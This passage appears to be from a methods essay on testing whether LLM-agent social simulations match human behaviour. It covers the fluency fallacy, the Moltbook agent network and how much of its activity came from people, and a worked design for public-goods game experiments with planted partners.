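Taillandier and colleagues use the term "fluency fallacy" for the failure to tell sound decisions from unsound ones when both come with a fluent explanation. They link it to a finding from psychology that people judge easily processed text more likely to be true. In Smallville, the agent Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, then added, though nobody had told her so, that he would make an announcement the next day. Someone who read only her answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

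They also propose a way to measure the fallacy:

fluency fallacy = 1 − P(a sound decision gets a higher plausibility rating than an unsound one)

Suppose a rater gives two sound decisions 8 and 6 out of 10, and two unsound ones 9 and 5. The sound decision scores higher in two of the four possible pairs, so the measure is 0.5, the same as for someone rating at random. A researcher who looked only at the high average for the unsound decisions (7) could not tell whether the rater was fooled or rates everything generously. Taillandier and colleagues have not yet tried the measure on real raters, so the strength of the fallacy is unknown. A researcher would also need an independent way to decide which decisions are sound, such as a record of who really owns what in the simulated town.

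Even raters who are never misled by fluent text can miss errors in how a group of agents behaves if they judge the agents one at a time. Suppose that everyone who hears a rumour tells either two others or nobody. If 40% of people pass it on, each hearer produces an average of 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 new hearers, and the rumour reaches about 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 people on average before it dies out. If 60% of agents pass it on, each hearer produces an average of 1.2 new hearers, and the rumour can reach nearly a third of a large town. Each agent would still look believable, because both responses are normal for people.

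Taillandier and colleagues call this the micro-to-macro validity gap. Flaws in a model affect individual agents, then spread or grow through their interactions until the group result is wrong but still looks plausible. The gap is hard to see in Smallville's group results. Over two simulated days, the number of agents who knew about Isabella's Valentine's Day party rose from one to 13 out of 25, and five of the 12 she had invited came. Park and colleagues confirmed from the memory records that these agents had really heard the news. But they had no human town for comparison, so nobody can tell whether 13 is too many. It might be, since they also noticed that the agents were overly cooperative and that Isabella rarely said no to a suggestion.

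### Moltbook, a social network for agents

In January 2026, observers gained far more text to judge from agents outside the laboratory when Moltbook appeared, a discussion site like Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, debated their own consciousness and written manifestos against humanity. Li (2026) recounts in *The Moltbook Illusion* that Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

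Researchers could also measure what the agents did. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from the site's first eight months. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, studied the first 40 days. Together with Li's figures, they allow a comparison with human platforms:

| Measure | Moltbook | Human platforms |
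|---|---|---|
| New comments as a post ages | Fall roughly in proportion to 1/age | The same on Twitter |
| Direct replies when a discussion is ten times larger | About 10 times as many | About 10 times as many |
| Upvotes when a discussion is ten times larger | About 6 times as many | About 10 times as many |
| Downvotes | 0.3% of votes | 10–20% of votes |
| Interactions that the other party returns | 1–3% | 20–60% |

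The number of comments per post was also heavy-tailed, as on Reddit, with most posts getting few comments and a few getting a huge number. But *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) points out that heavy tails and short paths between users can arise in many kinds of network, so they are weak evidence of human-like behaviour. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the network was comparable to human networks in size and number of links, but at or beyond the extremes of the human range on several measures of structure.

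Moltbook's threads grow almost entirely in width, and this unusual pattern makes them appear to match human threads on one measure. In human discussions on Reddit and Twitter, threads that are deep for their size tend to be narrow, and Moltbook's threads follow almost the same curve. But when De Marzo and colleagues looked at depth and width separately, they found that Moltbook's threads hardly got deeper as they grew. Half of those with at least 25 comments went no more than three replies deep.

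The low rate of returned interactions looks like the clearest difference from people, although the figures are not strictly comparable. The human range includes mutual follows on Twitter, which take less effort than replies. Zerhoudi and colleagues also missed some of the deeper replies when collecting their data. Measurement alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large, but the gap may reflect the agents' programs more than the models.

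Agents on Moltbook fetched a checklist from the site at regular intervals and worked through it. They upvoted little when the site only encouraged them to upvote good posts, and more once it made upvoting a step in the checklist. The agents also kept no memory between sessions, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. They rarely returned comments, but a person who forgot every conversation after each visit would rarely do so either.

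Human involvement makes the site harder still to interpret. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million registered agents, and a flaw let people post as any agent. Li tried to separate the two kinds of activity by timing, because an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals:

irregularity = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

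Gaps between posts of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours have a standard deviation about 0.18 times their mean, while for gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 9 hours the ratio is 1.15. Li classed accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li's thresholds put 15.3% in the autonomous group and 54.8% in the human-influenced group. The rest fell in between.

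Inferring human influence from irregular posting is reasonable but uncertain, since an agent might post irregularly because it found nothing to answer. Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. But Li gives contradictory descriptions of the recovery, reporting in one place that human-influenced accounts came back first and elsewhere crediting the early recovery to autonomous agents that needed no reconnecting.

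Li also traced six of the site's most famous themes, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous account. This is weak evidence because Li could classify the timing of only four of the six accounts that posted first, and four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51). Other findings also suggest human involvement. Claims of consciousness fell from 10.2% of posts to 4.0% after the shutdown, and the agents' habit of writing about "my human" followed wording in the site's instructions. A human may well have written the announcement of the new religion, so readers who thought it sounded human may have been right.

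Studies that look only at Moltbook can't show which patterns are unique to agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) names the lack of a matching human sample as its most important gap, and it could not confirm that every account belonged to a machine.

### Dismissing a real similarity

Observers can also be too sceptical. Li warns against treating Moltbook as pure fabrication, because tens of thousands of agents really were reading and answering one another. Millière and Rathkopf describe this bias, in which people discount an ability because a machine has it.

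De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied agents that left messages for one another on a public wiki. Each agent tended to choose a page, name or wording roughly in proportion to how often it appeared in what the agent could see. Models with one adjustable number each, in which agents mostly copied, reproduced much of the group's behaviour, including how often agents used each part of a name.

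Even if the agents were merely copying, that wouldn't show that nothing human-like was going on, because the same model, with similar settings, also describes how first names come into and go out of fashion among people. The wiki agents and parents choosing names may follow the same rule at this coarse level, even though what happens inside them differs. The evidence is stronger for the agents, because researchers knew what each one could have seen before it chose, which they rarely know about parents.

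### What each mistake costs

Suppose a town council wants to stop a false rumour that the mill is closing. It can hold a public meeting or ask the local social network to show the rumour to fewer people, and it runs a simulation to choose between them. The agents at the simulated meeting listen politely, give thoughtful reasons and change their minds. But the agents are more agreeable than the real residents, so if the council trusts these convincing transcripts, it may pay for a meeting that the residents ignore.

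The same simulation could make the social network's help look useless. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) points out that many policies work by changing what people see or can do. If the simulated residents only talk to one another, the simulation has no feed to change, and the council could reject a policy that would have worked. Li and Tao also warn that small changes to a persona's wording can alter which policy looks better, even if the conversations sound natural.

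Dismissing the simulation also has a drawback, because the council still has to decide and may then rely on the hunches of a few councillors. Even rather unrealistic agents might reveal that a draft announcement is ambiguous, and the council could check this by showing the announcement to ten residents. Taillandier and colleagues accept such exploratory uses under certain conditions, along with training games, but consider precise forecasts of a policy's effects unsupported.

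Which mistake is worse depends on the stakes. If p is the probability that the policy works as simulated, acting on the simulation pays on average when

p > loss if it fails / (loss if it fails + gain if it works)

If a meeting costs £5,000 when it fails and brings a net gain of £45,000 when it works, the council should hold it whenever p, the probability that it works, is above 10%. Refusing to hold it because the agents are only machines could then be an expensive mistake. But if a policy could lose £450,000 or gain £50,000, p has to be above 90%. Believable conversations between the agents should hardly raise the council's estimate of p, because a good language model would write them whether or not the policy worked.

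## How to design a simulation that tests the claim

Unlike a believable conversation, a useful test has to come out differently depending on whether the agents really resemble people. A researcher can design one in eight steps:

1. Say which kind of match the study tests: average, distribution, rule or process.
2. Choose human data that can show that kind of match.
3. Write down the rival explanations and what each one predicts.
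4. Fix the margins for success in advance.
5. Run simple rule-based agents through the same test.
6. Vary the model, the wording and the incentives.
7. Compare the agents with people studied after the model's training cut-off, the date at which its training data end.
8. Claim only what passed.

### The claim and the human data

A public-goods game makes a good example because so many people have played it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, describes a standard version. As in SILICA, four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. Every token they give to the common pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so in each round

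earnings = 20 − own gift + 0.4 × all four gifts

Each player earns 32 if everyone gives everything and 20 if nobody gives. But a player who gives nothing while the other three give everything earns 44.

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether agents respond to their partners' gifts as people do, which is a claim about a rule match. The familiar decline in people's gifts can't settle this, because researchers disagree about its cause. *The stability of conditional cooperation* describes two explanations. In one, people are conditional cooperators who give less when others disappoint them. In the other, people are mostly self-interested but take time to learn how the game works. Participants in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* learned to earn more even when their partners were computer players that chose at random, so people can learn without being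 disappointed by others. Gifts also don't always keep falling. In a 40-round game in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, they fell, recovered about halfway through and then fell again.

The researcher therefore needs human data on the response itself. *The determinants of trust* asked people how much they would give for each possible average gift by the others, and fitted a line to each person's answers. A slope of 0.5 means the person gives half a token more for each extra token the others give on average. But these people answered for every case at once, so people who play all ten rounds with the same partners as the agents would be a better baseline.

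Many studies have weaker human data than their questions require. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulations from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their agents with people in some way, and all of these checked the average. Only nine of the 14 also checked how much the agents varied, and seven of those found less variation than among people. Of all 21 simulations, nine asked questions that depend heavily on differences between people, such as how opinions polarise, but only four of these checked both the average and the variation. The sample is small, and because it comes from leading conferences and highly cited papers, ordinary practice may well be worse.

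They suggest asking whether the research question would still have an answer if every agent behaved like the average person. Imagine a town of 100 people in which one person starts a rumour unprompted, another repeats it after hearing it from one person, another after hearing it from two, and so on up to 99. If everyone can hear everyone else, each person sets off the next and the whole town repeats the rumour. On average, residents need to hear it from 49.5 people before repeating it, so if everyone behaved like the average resident, nobody would start the rumour.

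When agents vary too little, Wu and colleagues would limit researchers to qualitative claims about the group, as 18 of the 21 studies already did. In the rumour example, even a qualitative claim would be unjustified, because too little variety changes whether the rumour spreads at all. Wu and colleagues accept this for tipping points, which they list among the questions that may not suit current simulations.

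### Three rivals and their predictions

According to *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, a simulated outcome can come from patterns in the training data, from compliance with the role in the prompt, or from real interaction between the agents. Good predictions alone can't show which of these produced it. For the public-goods game, the researcher might consider three kinds of agent:

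- *Responders* give more when their partners give more.
- *Replayers* reproduce the decline described in their training data, whatever their partners do.
- *Givers* always give generously, perhaps because developers trained the model to be helpful.

Existing results don't rule out any of the three. Teo found that gifts by Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters stayed flat or rose over the rounds, while other models' gifts have fallen, as people's do. The researcher may also need a fourth rival for newer models, since *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models tend to keep their tokens and benefit from the others' gifts.

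To tell the rival explanations apart, the researcher puts one agent in a group with three planted partners, simple programs whose gifts the researcher controls.

| Change | Responders | Replayers | Givers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted partners raise their gifts every round | Gifts rise | Gifts fall as usual | Gifts stay high |
| Giving becomes profitable while the partners' gifts stay level | Gifts stay level, or rise if the agents also care about earnings | Gifts fall as usual | Gifts stay high |
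| The prompt lists the options from 20 to 0 instead of 0 to 20 | No change | No change | No change |

The researcher could make giving profitable by having each token in the pot pay 1.2 tokens to every player, so that the giver gains 0.2 on each one. A smaller change that left keeping tokens more profitable would not be an altered-payoff test. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three agents shared a pot that the game multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9. Even at 2.9, a giver got back only 2.9 / 3 = 0.97 of each token, so keeping it always paid better.

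None of the rival explanations predicts that the agents' gifts will change when the options appear in a different order. If the gifts do change, they depend partly on the layout of the prompt, and the researcher should be suspicious of the other two results as well.

### Margins and a trial run

Next, the researcher decides how closely the agents' results must match the human results. For example, the agents' average gift might have to be within one token of the human average in every round, and their slope within 0.2 of the human slope. The researcher could check both with the kind of equivalence test that SILICA used. The margins should depend on the simulation's purpose. If a difference of half a token would change a decision, a margin of one token is too wide. The researcher should also base estimates of uncertainty on the number of groups instead of the number of agents, because agents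 that play together influence one another.

It helps to try the test on hand-written agents before running a language model. Suppose a responder gives 10 tokens in the first round and then 90% of its partners' average gift in the previous round, while a replayer starts at 10 and gives 0.7 tokens less each round. By round 10, gifts fall to 10 × 0.9⁹ = 3.9 in a group of four responders and to 10 − 9 × 0.7 = 3.7 in a group of four replayers, so the two are hard to distinguish in the ordinary game. But if planted partners give 5 tokens in round 1 and one more in each later round, the responder gives 0.9 × 13 = 11.7 in round 10, while the replayer still gives 3.7.

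These agents also provide a baseline for the language model to beat. If the responder's one-line rule predicts people just as well, the language model adds nothing to the prediction. Li and Tao complain that studies rarely compare results with explicit baselines like these or report how much results vary from run to run.

### The right average from the wrong rule

Suppose the researcher now runs the language model and gets the results below. All of the numbers are invented.

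| Average gift, in tokens | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 7 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ordinary game* | | | | |
| People | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Agents | 10.3 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| *Game with planted partners* | | | | |
| Planted partners | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| People | 10.0 | 7.6 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| Agents | 10.2 | 8.0 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

In the ordinary game, the agents were never more than 0.3 tokens from the human average, well within the margin of one token. But when the planted partners raised their gifts by 6 tokens between rounds 4 and 10, people raised theirs by 4, while the agents lowered theirs by 3.7. The agents are not responders, so the claim of a rule match fails. A study that ran only the ordinary game would have missed this and reported a success.

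Further analysis of the ordinary game would not have revealed this. When all four agents' gifts fall by about the same amount each round, a line relating each agent's gift to its partners' previous gifts has a slope of about 1. The agents would look like perfect conditional cooperators even though none was reacting to the others. Planted partners solve this problem because the researcher sets their gifts, so they need not fall in step with the agent's own.

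The result fits replayers, but it would also fit self-interested agents that gradually learned to keep their tokens. The version in which giving is profitable can distinguish the two, because learners should end up giving nearly everything, while replayers' giving should still drop to about 4.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran part of this test on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*. Groups of ten players included zero, one or two planted partners that always gave everything they had. With no planted partners, the agents gave about 55% of their money at first, and this share fell by roughly 3 percentage points a round. One planted partner almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a slow rise. Pure replayers would have kept giving less even with planted partners.

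However, players in this game kept their earnings from round to round, so the planted partners also made everyone richer. The agents may have given a larger share because they had more to spare, which is a good reason to hand out the same 20 tokens every round. Hu, Jiang and colleagues then had the agents play one round with strangers, and having played with planted partners made no significant difference. They conclude that the agents had complied with a norm of generosity without adopting it. But they had no human players for comparison, and people might not have carried the generosity over to strangers either.

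### Varying the model and the wording

Language models can react strongly to the layout of a prompt, as the perturbation tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma showed. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that interaction between agents can greatly increase this sensitivity to the prompt. When GPT-5.2 played against four simple programs, rewriting its persona in a more descriptive style changed its cooperation rate by 27 percentage points on average. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the same rewriting changed it by 75 points. Interaction also increased the effect in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but reduced it in DeepSeek-V3.2. Rewording a prompt could therefore have little effect when an agent plays against simple programs but a large one when all the players are agents, so the researcher has to test the wording in both settings.

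The effect can also be hard to spot. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, Ye and colleagues wrote the same personas either as bullet points or as prose. The two versions of the GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but agreed on whose post to answer or share only 55% of the time. Counting posts, replies and reposts would have shown almost no difference, even though the prose versions interacted more with agents who disagreed with them.

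In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) varied seven design choices across 595 runs of a simulated social network. These included the language model, the number of agents, the shape of the network and whether a biased news account was present. The language model generally mattered most. It explained 27% of the variation in how easily a classifier could tell the agents' threads from human ones, and 9% of the variation in how far the group moved towards or away from agreement. The news account had no measurable effect.

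Some of the choices also affected one another. The opinions of agents running on a version of Qwen2.5 drifted apart, but the drift almost disappeared when the prompt included the agents' own earlier survey answers. Including those answers made no difference to the drift among agents running on Minitaur, a smaller relative of Centaur. It also made agents who changed their minds more likely to join the majority, but only in populations of 1,024 or more. Results from testing one choice at a time in a small population may therefore not hold in a large one. The study used only small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Most of its measures had no human baseline, so they show which choices change a simulation but not which make it more realistic.

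Testing every combination of three models, three wordings and two payoff rules in the public-goods game takes 18 versions. With 30 groups in each, that is 540 runs. A smaller design would leave out some combinations, but it should keep enough to show whether a change of wording has the same effect in each model.

### Calibration, validation and new human data

Calibration means adjusting a simulation until it fits known data, and validation means checking it against data not used in the adjustment. Larooij and Törnberg describe both as long-standing problems for agent-based models. In a hand-written model, calibration usually means changing numbers, such as the 90% in the responder's rule. With language models, researchers also calibrate when they reword a prompt or switch models to get a better fit. Cross and colleagues calibrated their agents by adding questions to the prompts until the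 agents reproduced a human experiment.

This is fine as long as the researcher doesn't also count the same data as a success. In the example, the researcher could use the ordinary game to settle on a prompt, then stop changing it and run the game with planted partners. If the agents fail and the researcher rewrites the prompt again, the planted-partner data also become calibration data, and the next version needs a new test.

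The model's training data can also contaminate the test. Wu and colleagues warn that many claimed predictions are "retrodictions" of events that may be in the training data, and that a model may recognise an event even after researchers remove the names. The final comparison should therefore use human data collected after the training cut-off.

A recent date is not enough, though, because if new participants play the ordinary game, their gifts will probably decline as usual, and replayers will predict this. The new experiment should include something whose result could not have been in the model's training data, such as partners whose gifts rise, collapse and rise again. Even if the model predicts how people respond, that won't show that it processes information as they do. The paper on agents in the wild accepts that GPT-4 predicted human responses well in experiments from after its cut-off,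 but denies that this shows how the social outcome came about.

### Matching several patterns at once

Ecologists have long had a similar problem, because animals can't explain their behaviour. They use pattern-oriented modelling, which requires a model to reproduce several patterns at once, preferably at different scales. *SLALOM* (Lee and Seering, 2026) mentions research on schools of fish in which simple measures of distance could not distinguish between competing theories.

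In the public-goods game, the patterns might be the average first gift, the decline in gifts over the rounds, the range from people who give nothing to people who give everything, and the response to planted partners. If a wrong model had a 30% chance of matching each pattern by luck, and the patterns were independent, it would match all four about 0.3⁴ = 0.8% of the time. Overlapping patterns provide less protection against lucky matches. Any agent whose gifts start at 10 and fall steadily to 4 will also match the average for round 5, so that average should not count as another success.

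Lee and Seering apply the idea to how groups change over time. They worry about simulations that reach the correct end state by the wrong route. From recordings of 15 four-person design teams, they calculated a normal range for several measures at four stages of a project. One measure is how unequally the members talk, where 0 means they all talk equally. It averaged about 0.48 early on, fell to 0.32 and ended at 0.35. A simulated team has to fall within the normal ranges at every stage. So far they have tried the method only on three made-up teams, and it needs detailed human records that rarely exist.

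They also argue that researchers need not look inside a language model if its agents pass through the right stages. This may be reasonable for a policy simulation, but it would not show that the agents process information as people do. Sen, Ahnert and colleagues (2025) note in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models* that equifinality applies to groups too, so matching more patterns rules out more alternatives but never all of them.

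### How far the conclusion can go

If the agents had passed, the researcher could report that agents running on the tested models raised their gifts in response to partners about as much as the tested people did, in this game and under these wordings. The researcher should not shorten this to "AI agents cooperate like humans". SILICA's tiers and the Mechanism Plausibility Scale both tie the strength of a claim to its evidence. Ye and colleagues propose a card on which researchers record the claim before testing it, then judge it robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. Limited scope and sensitivity to implementation are easy to confuse. A claim is limited in scope if agents cooperate only when giving pays, because incentives matter to people too, but it is sensitive to implementation if they cooperate only when the persona is in bullet points.

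Few teams can afford to collect new human data for every simulation. In *Time to Close the Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Puelma Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should put less effort into building new simulators and more into shared benchmarks, open data and repeatable evaluations. They fear that governments and health agencies will otherwise start relying on unvalidated simulators. Shared data would make the planted-partner test much cheaper, because every team could use the results of one good human experiment. But open data also end up in training sets, so the benchmark's organizers would have to keep some of the human results private and replace them periodically.

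### Uses that need no process match

Most uses of a simulation do not require agents to think as people do.

| Use | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Finding confusing questions in a draft survey | No proven match, because people can check each problem |
| Suggesting hypotheses to test on people | No proven match |
| Forecasting an average in familiar conditions | Average match |
| Estimating how many residents a policy would harm | Distribution match |
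| Comparing policies that change people's situation | Rule match for changes of that kind |
| Explaining how people decide | Process match |

Anthis and colleagues argue that simulations are already good enough for the first two uses. They say that in a pilot study, finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives, because the main study will test those possibilities on people. A researcher might simulate 20 versions of a public-goods game, find that three produce unusual behaviour, and run only those three with human players. If two turn out to be false alarms, the researcher has lost some time but has not misled anyone.

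They also call human-looking results that come from non-human mechanisms "alienness", and regard it as a problem to solve before simulations can have widespread, long-term use. How much it matters depends on the field. A macroeconomist may need little detail about individual minds, whereas a cognitive psychologist is trying to explain them.

Exploratory use is harder to justify when the agents find no problems. Because agents tend to vary less than people, a survey question that all 100 simulated residents understand may still confuse some real residents.
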